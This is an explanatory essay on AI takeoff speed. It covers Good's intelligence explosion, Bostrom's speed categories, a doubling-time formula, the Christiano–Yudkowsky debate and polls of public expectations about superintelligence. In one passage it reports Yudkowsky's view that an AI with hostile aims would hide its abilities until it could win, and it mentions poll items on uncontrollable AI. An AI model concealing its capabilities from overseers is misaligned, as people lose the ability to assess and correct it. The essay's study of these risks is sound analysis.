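# How the public pictures the speed of AI takeoff, and the historical analogies used to explain it

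## What takeoff speed means and where experts divide

AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and takeoff speed is how quickly it happens. Human-level AI usually means AI that does nearly all intellectual work as well as people do, though definitions vary by author. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of that work. Specialists' estimates of how long takeoff would take range from hours to decades, and some expect no takeoff at all.

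The length of a takeoff matters because it limits what anyone can do while the change is under way. A fast takeoff, which most authors take to mean days to about a year, is too quick for society to adjust while it happens. A gradual takeoff spreads over years or decades, with large visible effects along the way. Many authors call the gradual kind a "slow takeoff", though it would not feel slow to the people living through it.

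### When it comes, how fast it climbs, how soon people use it

Someone who says that AI is moving too fast may be talking about timelines, takeoff speed or diffusion. A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves after it reaches that level. Diffusion is the spread of a technology, once invented, through firms, institutions and daily life.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished when human-level AI will arrive from how fast it will improve afterward. A person can believe both that human-level AI is very far off and that progress from there will be very rapid. The philosopher David Chalmers held roughly that pair of views. In *The Singularity* (2010), he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. Yet he thought it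 not unreasonable to expect superintelligence within years of the first AI smarter than the smartest human.

Old forecasts that failed count against their timelines, but they aren't evidence about takeoff speed, which is measured only from the point when human-level AI exists. The statistician I. J. Good, for example, guessed that very intelligent machines would arrive in 1978, and later guessed 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known advocate of fast takeoff, named 2021 in a 1996 article and later disowned the estimate.

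Diffusion can move at a different speed from both. Yudkowsky used vaccines as an example in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of his debate with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the wait is bureaucracy, so designing one in an hour would do little good. AI could likewise improve quickly in laboratories while daily life barely changed. Conversely, if AI stopped improving tomorrow, firms would still spend years learning to use what they already had, and their employees might think AI was speeding up.

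People who tell a pollster that AI is "going too fast" may be worried about near-term layoffs, so the pollster learns little about how they picture takeoff.

### From Good's explosion to Bostrom's categories

The idea that machines might rapidly improve themselves goes back to Good (1962). In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good wrote that the main problem would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage Good expected an "explosive" development in science, meaning, according to a note, far faster than has ever occurred in any science before. Medicine,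 for instance, would make giant strides every month.

Three years later Good condensed the idea into a paragraph that later authors keep quoting. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

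Good's argument does not show that takeoff would be fast. He gives a reason to expect that each machine can build a better one, but no reason to expect each one to be built faster than the last. His premises would all hold even if each machine took a century to build its successor.

Other writers filled the gap with computer speed. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out what Chalmers calls the speed explosion. In his account, processing speed doubles at regular intervals, say every two years, until human-level AIs take over the design work. Those AIs then run faster on each new generation of chips, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Chalmers distinguishes this from Good's argument, since machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse. If both happen together, each accelerates the other. People often call the outcome "the singularity", a term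 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced in 1983. It has since taken on several meanings, from fast and unpredictable change to a literal infinity.

Bostrom (2009) described one extreme version in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book. A "seed AI" makes a smarter copy of itself, the copy does the same, each cycle is quicker than the last, and radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or even hours. Bostrom also allowed for a more gradual transition in the essay, and in the book he set out a scale for the full range of speeds.

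On that scale, takeoff begins when a machine matches a representative adult with the information sources and tools of a developed country in 2014. It ends with a machine vastly more capable than humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough to train new experts, negotiate treaties and try one policy after another. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so existing institutions could respond, but nobody would have time to build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and the outcome depends on the preparations people have already made. Bostrom argued that a slow takeoff was improbable, though he admitted that it might strike many readers as the most likely.

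These brackets never became standard. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months and slow if it takes years or decades. A three-year takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition but slow by theirs, and two experts who both predict a "slow" takeoff may mean durations that differ by a century. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also allow a different endpoint, a world where AI does almost all economically productive work.

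### The feedback loop in one formula

Bostrom treats the speed of takeoff as the skilled effort going into improving a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Past a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. But the next improvement may also be harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy ones first. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether effort grows faster than recalcitrance.

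A short formula captures the contest. Suppose that capability, on some scale, takes *d* months to double the first time, and that each later doubling takes *k* times as long as the one before. All the doublings together take

*T* = *d* + *dk* + *dk*² + *dk*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *k*), provided that *k* is below 1.

To see why, multiply the series by *k* and subtract the result from the original. Everything cancels except the first term, which leaves *T*(1 − *k*) = *d*. When *k* is below 1, the growing effort outruns the growing difficulty, and an endless list of doublings fits into a finite time. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes twelve months:

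| *k* | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 | 39 months | 12/0.3 = 40 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | no finite total |
| 1.2 | 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 | 26 years | no finite total |

Ten doublings multiply capability by 1,024. Suppose each doubling takes *k* times as long as the one before. At *k* = 1, growth is exponential, with the same percentage added every year. At *k* = 1.2, capability still rises without limit, but the yearly percentage shrinks. Yudkowsky's 1996 article used *k* = 0.5 and a first doubling of two years. The next doublings take one year, six months and three months, and the infinite series adds up to four years.

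The infinity should not be taken literally. Chalmers notes that physics sets limits, though human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, point out that returns to effort eventually fall, so accelerating growth is always the steep part of an S-curve. The formula in the first row of the table must therefore stop working by month 40, and what matters is how far capability has climbed by then.

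*k* alone does not determine how fast a takeoff is. A takeoff can be fast without accelerating: if the first doubling takes one month and *k* is exactly 1, ten doublings take ten months. And if *k* is barely below 1, the explosion can take longer than a human lifetime. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of Google making its search product 10% faster. Google's staff might spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, so they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. That is a *k* of about 0.9995. If the first such improvement took a year, the complete series would take 2,000 years. Many companies have feedback loops like this, and a feedback loop alone does not make a takeoff fast.

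For AI research the loop could be much tighter. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models this loop with computing power held constant. Better AI provides more research labour, which produces better software and therefore better AI. Davidson and colleagues define *r* as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Their central estimate for AI software is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

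If research labour grows in step with software quality, an *r* of 1.2 gives a *k* of about 0.89. With a twelve-month first doubling, the 40 months in the table become about nine years. The bottom of the range gives a *k* of almost 3, which means progress slows down. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop accelerates by itself at about 50%, rising to about 90% if AI also designs the chips and robots build the chip factories. These odds leave out regulation and anything else people might do to slow progress, and the researchers present the work as a rough note. The dispute is about the value of *r*, and a range that includes both slowdown and explosion does little to settle it.

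### Christiano's economic test

AI capability has no agreed unit, so people can argue indefinitely about whether it has doubled. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* instead defines takeoff speed by growth in world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without that earlier four-year doubling.

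World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay that summarises the debate. That is growth of about 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years would require about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%.

So on the "slow" path, the world economy grows almost seven times as fast as it does now for a period before it starts doubling every year. During that period, it grows as much in four years as it would in 25 at today's rates. People who take "slow takeoff" to mean gradual change, with plenty of time for everyone to adjust, are mistaken.

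Christiano went further and argued that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. In the years before superintelligence, weaker systems would already be transforming the economy, whereas in a fast takeoff those years would look fairly ordinary. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because the two sides don't share a fixed date for superintelligence, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects at a later date. Yudkowsky is right about the dates, but a slow takeoff would still bring big effects at an earlier stage of AI, which is what matters to someone wondering how much warning there will be.

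*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve quite gradually and still fail this test, because AI may remain a small part of the economy until shortly before it becomes the largest part. A reply to that post, evidently by Christiano, calculates where the boundary lies. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was barely more than 1. With a little growth in human output, the total just about doubles over those four years. Tripling every year is therefore almost exactly at the boundary, and anything quicker counts as a fast takeoff.

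Real economies would differ from this sketch in ways that favour both slow and fast takeoff. Takeoff could be slower because people and AI systems get more done together than apart, and because new computers take time to build. It could be faster if companies put most of their AI labour straight back into AI research. In the same reply, the writer raises their probability of a fast takeoff, by this test, from 30% to between 40 and 50%. Nearly all of that is for outcomes close to the boundary between slow and fast, with less than 10% for a sudden leap from a world that looks ordinary. Much of the answer depends on revenue. If AI earns tens of trillions of dollars a year before it becomes transformative, a slow takeoff is very likely.

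### Where the experts stand

Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff, lasting between a few hours and a few years depending on when one starts counting, mainly because an AI could improve itself. It could read its own source code, copy itself and experiment on the copies, and humans have no experience of doing anything like that to themselves. In the 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky imagined minds that run a million times as fast as ours, completing a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and asked whether they would still need eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips. Yudkowsky also expects the economy to give little warning, because regulators keep useful products off the market and an AI with hostile aims has reason to hide its abilities until it can win. Even smooth progress could look abrupt. If an AI's IQ tripled every year, the rise from 5 to 15 might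 merit only a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 would overturn society. In 2021, Yudkowsky's central forecast was that the world economy would keep growing at around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

Christiano also expects runaway growth but disagrees about what comes before it. He argues that before AI is great at improving AI, it will be mediocre at it, and mediocre AI will already be valuable enough to change the world. Companies will be looking hard for ways to make their systems more useful, so they will quickly find any easy trick that makes a product ten times better, leaving few big jumps for later. The resulting growth curve is continuous but very steep. Along the way, researchers could test systems slightly below the human level, governments would have time to react, and no single developer would control the outcome. Christiano took over the gradualist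 side of the debate from the economist Robin Hanson, who models AI on earlier eras of economic growth. Yudkowsky's main reply is that a system with 95% of the necessary ideas may have far less than 10% of the effect. Most of their disagreement is over whether nearly good enough AI has nearly as much effect, as Christiano's curve requires, or whether AI changes little below some threshold, in which case the economy could look normal right up until takeoff.

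Others expect no takeoff, only ordinary technical change. They see AI as another general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity, which people use across the economy and keep improving for decades. The essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is a prominent statement of this view. Good sketched a version in 1962, in which machines might turn out to be merely "fantastically useful", quick at translation, music and poetry but uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, and the view does not depend on one. The writer Kevin Kelly argues that faster thinking cannot speed up progress very much, because progress soon has to wait for slower processes. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls a takeoff in hours or days absurd because scientific and engineering projects do not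 run on such timescales. This objection applies to Bostrom's fast category but does not rule out a takeoff over several years.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett as sceptics of the loop itself. They doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a single tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or a little over three doublings. After that, AI research would again have to wait for more chips and experiments. Their doubt supports the no-takeoff view but does not prove it, since a person can share it and still expect AI to have large economic effects. Christiano's test gives no result for a world of ordinary technical change, because neither the four-year doubling nor the one-year doubling ever comes.

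## How fast people think AI is moving, and whether they expect it to stop

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and about half say it is moving faster than they expected. It is less clear whether they expect AI to ever become more intelligent than people, because a majority say yes to one version of the question and no to another.

### "Too fast" and "faster than expected"

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults by telephone in March 2026 and asked whether AI development was moving faster than they expected, not as fast, or about as fast. Just over half (51%) said faster, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. Women were more likely than men to say faster (56% to 45%), and Democrats more likely than Republicans (58% to 51%). Age made little difference, except that people born before 1946 were less likely to say faster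 (42%) and more likely to give no opinion.

In early May, the polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens for *The Economist*, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" Of these, 71% said it was moving too fast, 27% that the pace was right and 2% that it was too slow. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development* put the 51% and the 71% together in one line. The two pollsters asked different people different questions, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show that 20% of Americans expected this speed and dislike it. Someone who calls the pace too fast may have expected this pace or a faster one.

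Later polls gave slightly lower figures. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found 65% for too quickly, 22% for about the right pace and 1% for too slowly. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported that a September poll of Americans by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found 64% for too fast, 27% for about right and 8% for too slow. The lower figures probably reflect differences between the polls rather than a change in opinion. YouGov offered no "not sure" option in early May, whereas 12% of the people in its next poll gave none of the three answers. Among those who did give one, 74% said too quickly. The September poll came from a different pollster with its own methods. Roughly two-thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast throughout the period, with no clear trend. In September, CBS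 News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

"Too fast" is a value judgement that compares the pace of AI with the pace a person would like, and people have many reasons for wanting a slower one. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who pictured self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He could worry about that kind of diffusion without having any opinion on what happens after human-level AI.

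Fear of losing work doesn't by itself explain why people think AI is moving too fast. In YouGov's early May poll, 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs that they and their families depend on (YouGov, 2026). Yet this group was the least likely to call the pace too fast (64%), while people of 65 and over, many of them retired, were the most likely (79%). General feelings about AI may matter more. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be pessimistic about its long-term impact (59% to 46%) and to think it was moving too fast (77% to 68%).

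The answer "faster than expected" depends on what each person expected, which Quinnipiac did not ask. Someone who never thought a computer would write an essay could answer "faster", and so could a researcher who has just moved a forecast of human-level AI from 2040 to 2035. A person who expects a takeoff lasting days could truthfully answer "about as fast as I expected" until it began. The 51% figure measures surprise at progress so far, so it has some bearing on timelines but almost none on takeoff speed.

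One survey asked separately what people want and what they expect. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from technology, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and gave them short definitions of expert-level and superhuman AI. According to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), only 5% wanted either kind developed "as quickly as possible", yet around half expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards. This expectation is about how soon advanced AI will arrive, and a person could hold it while expecting progress to stop soon afterwards.

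### Whether AI will stop at the human level

In an October 2025 poll for Yahoo, YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults how likely each of five predictions was to come true "at some point in the future". For the prediction "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence", 22% said very likely and 39% said somewhat likely, a total of 61%. Taken at face value, this means most Americans expect AI to stop at or below the human level.

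That prediction combines two claims, that AI will keep improving and that it will surpass people, and nearly everyone agrees with the first. A respondent who felt sure of the first and had no firm view on the second might well have called the whole prediction likely. YouGov also gave no "not sure" option, so everyone who answered had to pick a side.

Five months later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how likely it is that AI will "eventually become more intelligent than people."

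| View in April 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| AI has already passed people | 10% |
| Likely to happen (20% very, 24% somewhat) | 44% |
| Unlikely to happen (14% ruled it out more firmly than the other 13%) | 27% |
| Not sure | 19% |

Here 54% thought that AI would surpass people or already had, and 27% thought it unlikely. Without the "not sure" answers, the 54% becomes 67%. In October, the 39% who called the "never surpass" prediction unlikely were presumably the people who expected AI to surpass humans. If both polls measured the same belief, the share of people holding it rose from 39% to 67% in five months. AI did improve over those months, but attitudes to its pace barely moved in 2026, and the change of wording is a far more likely explanation. Most people rate the prediction they are given as likely, whether it is that AI will surpass humans or that it never will.

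Repeating a poll with the same wording would avoid this problem, but Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that long-run comparable data on opinions about AI is rare. YouGov runs one of the few such series. About twice a year since January 2021, it has asked a little over 1,000 American adults which of several statements about robots they most agree with. Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) lists the options: most robots have already developed higher intelligence than humans, robots will be able to in the future, robots never will, none of these, and don't know. TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023) reported that in YouGov's British polling, 50% thought robots would be able to develop higher levels of intelligence, 19% took the opposite view and 18% didn't know.

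The wording makes even this series awkward to use. Someone who thinks a chatbot is already smarter than people can't easily agree that "most robots" are, since most robots do jobs like welding car bodies or vacuuming floors. Saying that robots "will be able to" exceed humans is also a claim about what is possible, which is weaker than a forecast.

YouGov also asked people to compare AI with professionals at ten tasks in 2025 and again in April 2026, which allows a rough comparison over time. The share rating AI better than professionals rose from 42% to 47% for translation and from 29% to 34% for creating software, but fell from 16% to 14% for driving. The average across the ten tasks rose from 21% to 23%, which could be sampling noise.

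In the April survey, YouGov also asked people to make the same comparison for a decade from now:

| Rate AI better than professionals at | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Writing novels | 13% | 17% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
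| Average of all 22 tasks | 19% | 23% |

People seem to expect AI to improve very little over the next ten years. The largest gain for any task is nine points, for medical diagnosis, and translation declines. Because the table counts people, it would not show someone who expects AI to go from much worse than professionals to only somewhat worse. But there is little sign of that shift either. The share who rate AI "much worse" at scientific research falls only from 21% to 20%.

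The scientific research row matters most for takeoff because an intelligence explosion depends on AI doing research. Only 28% expect AI to be better than professional researchers in ten years, and another 19% expect it to be about equal. These answers are hard to reconcile with a takeoff within the decade. They are narrowly compatible with 54% expecting AI to surpass people eventually, since "eventually" may mean long after 2036.

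### People who called incompatible outcomes likely

YouGov's October 2025 poll also found that 63% of respondents thought AI was likely to become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it", while 61% thought it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Because these figures add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have called both outcomes likely. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 38%.

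A respondent could, with some effort, reconcile the two predictions. AI no smarter than a person might still escape control if it ran in millions of copies, although the prediction is that people lose control because of AI's intellectual advancement. A respondent might also call anything with a 40% chance "somewhat likely", and two incompatible outcomes can each have a 40% chance. Only 22% called the ceiling very likely and 25% called the loss of control very likely, so there may be nobody who gave that answer to both. Many of the people who called both outcomes likely were probably unsure and had no way to say so.

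A majority of people called each of the five predictions likely, which also suggests that they were inclined to say "likely" to whatever they read. The other three predictions were that AI would be able to perform any intellectual task a human can (64%), help to solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change (60%), and destroy humanity (53%).

The last of these shows how much poll results can vary. Five months later, 45% told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. In the poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov asked whether people agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, a claim adapted from Yudkowsky. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. Then in September Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival.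 These results don't necessarily conflict, because people can be concerned about a risk without believing that catastrophe is certain. But someone could cite one of these polls to argue that the public fears extinction and another to argue that it doesn't.

Beliefs about how clever AI is *today* are no firmer. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 43% rated AI's thinking and reasoning worse than those of humans, 21% about the same and 17% better, a margin of 26 points for worse. In July, YouGov asked about AI's thinking again in a survey that also compared AI with toddlers, college professors and Donald Trump. This time AI came out ahead of humans by four points, according to YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, a swing of 30 points in under two months. The inclusion of toddlers probably changed what respondents took "thinking" to mean, since it is hard to believe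 that so many people changed their minds so quickly. Respondents also rated AI above Democrats by 13 points and above Republicans by 15, both larger margins than for humans in general. YouGov attributes this to each party's members having a low opinion of the other party's intelligence.

People's opinions about whether AI will do good or harm are steadier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. The results, published in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), include no question on pace, but they show how much individuals' answers changed. For AI's expected impact on the United States over ten years, the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match in how people ranked and 0 would mean no relationship.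 Their reports of how often they used AI were about as steady (0.66). The 0.64 figure covers only 1,089 people, apparently because it leaves out those who answered "not sure", so it may make opinion look firmer than it is.

Even so, Americans seem to have a fairly stable attitude to AI without a settled view of how intelligent it will become. When pollsters ask whether there is a limit to AI's intelligence, respondents often form their opinion only on reading the question.

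### What each belief implies about takeoff

Three different beliefs can be found in these answers, even if many people drift between them.

Some people expect AI to improve until it reaches human level and then stop, so they don't expect a takeoff. In 1962, Good allowed for this possibility. People who hold this view can still expect fast progress up to that point. Someone might think that AI will match most workers within three years, and find that far too fast, but expect it to improve no further.

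Others expect AI to keep improving past the human level. The 44% who told YouGov in April that AI was likely to become more intelligent than people come closest to this view. But YouGov asked only whether AI would "eventually" do so, so their answers don't show how fast they expect it to happen. Yudkowsky and Christiano would both have to answer "likely", as would someone who expects a slow climb over three centuries. Some of the 44% may not expect a complete takeoff at all, since a machine slightly more intelligent than people would fall well short of superintelligence.

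Ten percent of respondents think AI is already more intelligent than people. Few of them can mean that it is far beyond people in general, since only 3% of the answers in the same survey rated it much better than professionals at running a business, and 6% at scientific research. They may be thinking of how much a chatbot knows or how quickly it replies. Taken literally, their view is that takeoff has started and life has carried on more or less as usual, which suggests a gradual takeoff, if it suggests any speed.

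To learn which takeoff speed people expect, a pollster would have to ask whether they think AI could design better AI, and whether progress would then speed up. YouGov and Annenberg published no AI questions about this from the polls above, and Quinnipiac reported no findings on it in March. Other pollsters may have asked the general public about self-improving AI or an intelligence explosion. Among these polls, the October prediction about AI too advanced to control comes closest, but it doesn't show how fast a takeoff people expect, since they could also lose control of AI at the end of a thirty-year takeoff.

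## The gap people expect between human-level AI and superintelligence

Some pollsters have asked the public when they expect human-level AI and superintelligence to each arrive. The gap between a person's two answers implies how fast or gradual a takeoff they expect. Someone who answers 2030 and 2031, for example, expects a much faster takeoff than someone who answers 2030 and 2060.

Four surveys allow some version of this inference. Taken at face value, their results suggest that the public expects the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take anywhere from no time to about a decade. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in how the pollsters worded their questions and summarised the answers.

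### The gaps as they first appear

In mid-2023 the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, surveyed 1,099 American adults as a one-time supplement to its regular survey on AI, Morality and Sentience (AIMS). *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports that respondents were asked how many years it would take for someone to create the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), the first human-level AI and the first artificial superintelligence. They could type a number, or say that it already existed or never would. According to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), the medians were two years for AGI and five for both human-level AI and superintelligence, implying no gap between the last two.

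*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a poll of Americans by the research company Public First. Asked when an AI would first be as smart as a human, 55% said by the end of the 2030s, including 28% who thought it had already happened. The total was 56% a year earlier. Around half expected AI to reach at least ten times the human level by the end of the 2040s, roughly a decade later.

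In Sweden, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed 1,026 people between June and October 2024. They asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans, and separately whether it would lead to superintelligent machines that humans cannot control. People who said yes then chose a period. Adding up the periods gives these totals:

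| Expected within | AI does all jobs as well as humans | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 years | 13.1% | 9.5% |
| 15 years | 19.8% | 17.1% |
| 20 years | 22.9% | 23.2% |
| Ever | 28.4% | 33.9% |

Most Swedish respondents expected neither AI that does all jobs (AGI) nor superintelligence. Among those who expected each, the median estimate was about 11 years for AGI and about 15 years for superintelligence, a gap of about four years. These medians assume that answers are spread evenly within each time period. Of the respondents who expected AGI at all, 70% put it within 15 years, although Fors Connolly and colleagues describe respondents as projecting it beyond 20.

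In the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 poll, the most recent to cover both milestones, 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five.

| Survey | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, US, 2023 | median 5 years | median 5 years | none |
| Public First, US, 2024 | 55% by end of 2030s | about half by end of 2040s | about 10 years |
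| Sweden, 2024 | median about 11 years, among believers | median about 15 years, among believers | about 4 years |
| Future of Life Institute, US, 2025 | 49% within 2 years | 49% within 5 years | 3 years |

### A difference of medians is not a median gap

Every figure in the last column compares one summary of the whole sample with another. None of them is the gap that a typical respondent expects, and the two can be far apart. Take three people:

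| | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Own gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | year 1 | year 11 | 10 years |
| Second person | year 2 | year 3 | 1 year |
| Third person | year 30 | year 31 | 1 year |
| Median | year 2 | year 11 | 1 year |

Two of the three people expect takeoff to last a year, but the medians for the two events are nine years apart, which looks like a gradual takeoff. This happens because the medians come from different people. The second person's forecast is the median for human-level AI, and the first person's is the median for superintelligence.

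Averages don't have this problem, because the difference between two average dates always equals the average gap. Here the average dates are year 11 and year 15, and the average gap is four years. But an answer of "never" can't be averaged, and one extreme answer can badly distort the result. In a sample the size of the AIMS supplement, a single answer of 10,000 years would make the average nine years later.

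The Sentience Institute left out people who answered "never", which can hide a gap completely. Suppose five people expect human-level AI in 1, 1, 5, 20 and 20 years. The first three expect superintelligence four years later, in 5, 5 and 9 years, and the other two say it will never come. With the "never" answers excluded, the median is five years for both events, as in the AIMS results, even though nobody in the group expects a takeoff shorter than four years.

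The Future of Life Institute's figures are percentages of all respondents, so they avoid this problem, but they don't show how each person's two answers relate. The 49% who expect expert-level AI within two years and the 49% who expect superhuman AI within five could in principle be entirely different people, since together they make up 98% of the sample. The published totals would fit a public in which half expect expert-level AI in four years and superhuman AI a few weeks later, while the other half expect expert-level AI very soon and superhuman AI much later or never. They would also fit one in which nearly everyone expects a gap of about three years.

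The median gap is found by subtracting each respondent's date for human-level AI from their date for superintelligence, then taking the median of those differences. Anyone could do this for the AIMS survey, since the Sentience Institute has released its raw data. The result would still depend on whether respondents meant different things by the two terms.

### Whether people tell the milestones apart

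Pauketat and colleagues left AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence undefined to see how people would respond to the words themselves. The answers suggest that many people were guessing. Specialists often treat AGI and human-level AI as nearly the same thing, but the median AIMS estimates for them were three years apart. The median estimates for human-level AI and superintelligence were the same year, even though the two differ by definition. If estimates for near-synonyms can be three years apart, a gap of zero or three years between other terms doesn't mean much.

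The five-year figure is also suspect, because people may just type 5 when they mean "fairly soon". In the main AIMS survey that spring, the median for *sentient* AI, meaning AI that can feel happiness or suffering, was also five years. Answers rounded to the nearest five years can't show whether people expect a fast takeoff, because rounding distorts short gaps the most. Someone whose real guesses are three and seven years might type 5 for both, which hides a four-year gap. Someone else whose guesses are seven and eight might type 5 and 10, which turns a one-year gap into a five-year one.

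In the Public First poll, over 40% of Americans thought an AI would need emotions to match human intelligence. Someone with that view might expect a machine that outperforms every living scientist to arrive before human-level AI, if they think such a machine would feel nothing. Many were also new to the idea of superintelligence, since 44% said they hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to build one.

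The Swedish answers go further and reverse the usual order of events. More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence (33.9%) than expected AI to do every job as well as humans (28.4%), so at least 5% of respondents must have expected the first without the second. Those two answers can be consistent, because "all types of jobs" includes roofing and midwifery, and a machine could outthink everyone on Earth without being able to fix a roof. But for these respondents, takeoff doesn't start when AI can do all jobs. The superintelligence question is also flawed, because someone who expects a superintelligence that obeys people should answer no.

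Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have made respondents more sceptical. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance of machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116. Describing human-level AI in these two ways changed the forecast by 69 years, several times more than any gap in the table above.

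Clear definitions help, but less than one might hope. The Future of Life Institute defined expert-level AI as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks, including writing the software that runs critical infrastructure. About half of its respondents expected this by autumn 2027. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated forecasting survey of experts, skilled forecasters and members of the US public. In spring 2026, its participants forecast a narrower milestone, the date when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The public's median was 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The two surveys used different samples and formats, but it's still odd to expect AI to match experts at nearly everything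 ten years before it can reliably do a day's programming. People seem to give earlier dates for a broad description than for a specific test.

### The start of takeoff has a steadier date than the end

The earliest survey here with a careful definition covered only human-level AI. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human within 10, 20 and 50 years. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives median answers of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the forecasts into one curve, it reached 50% in 2026.

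A 2017 pilot used a different definition, describing an AI that completes tasks and makes decisions as successfully as the average human. The medians were 44%, 62% and 83% for roughly the same intervals, about five to ten points lower than in the main survey. So this change of wording mattered less than the one Fors Connolly and colleagues describe. People with degrees in computer science or engineering gave similar answers to everyone else for the first two dates but were less confident about the third (73%).

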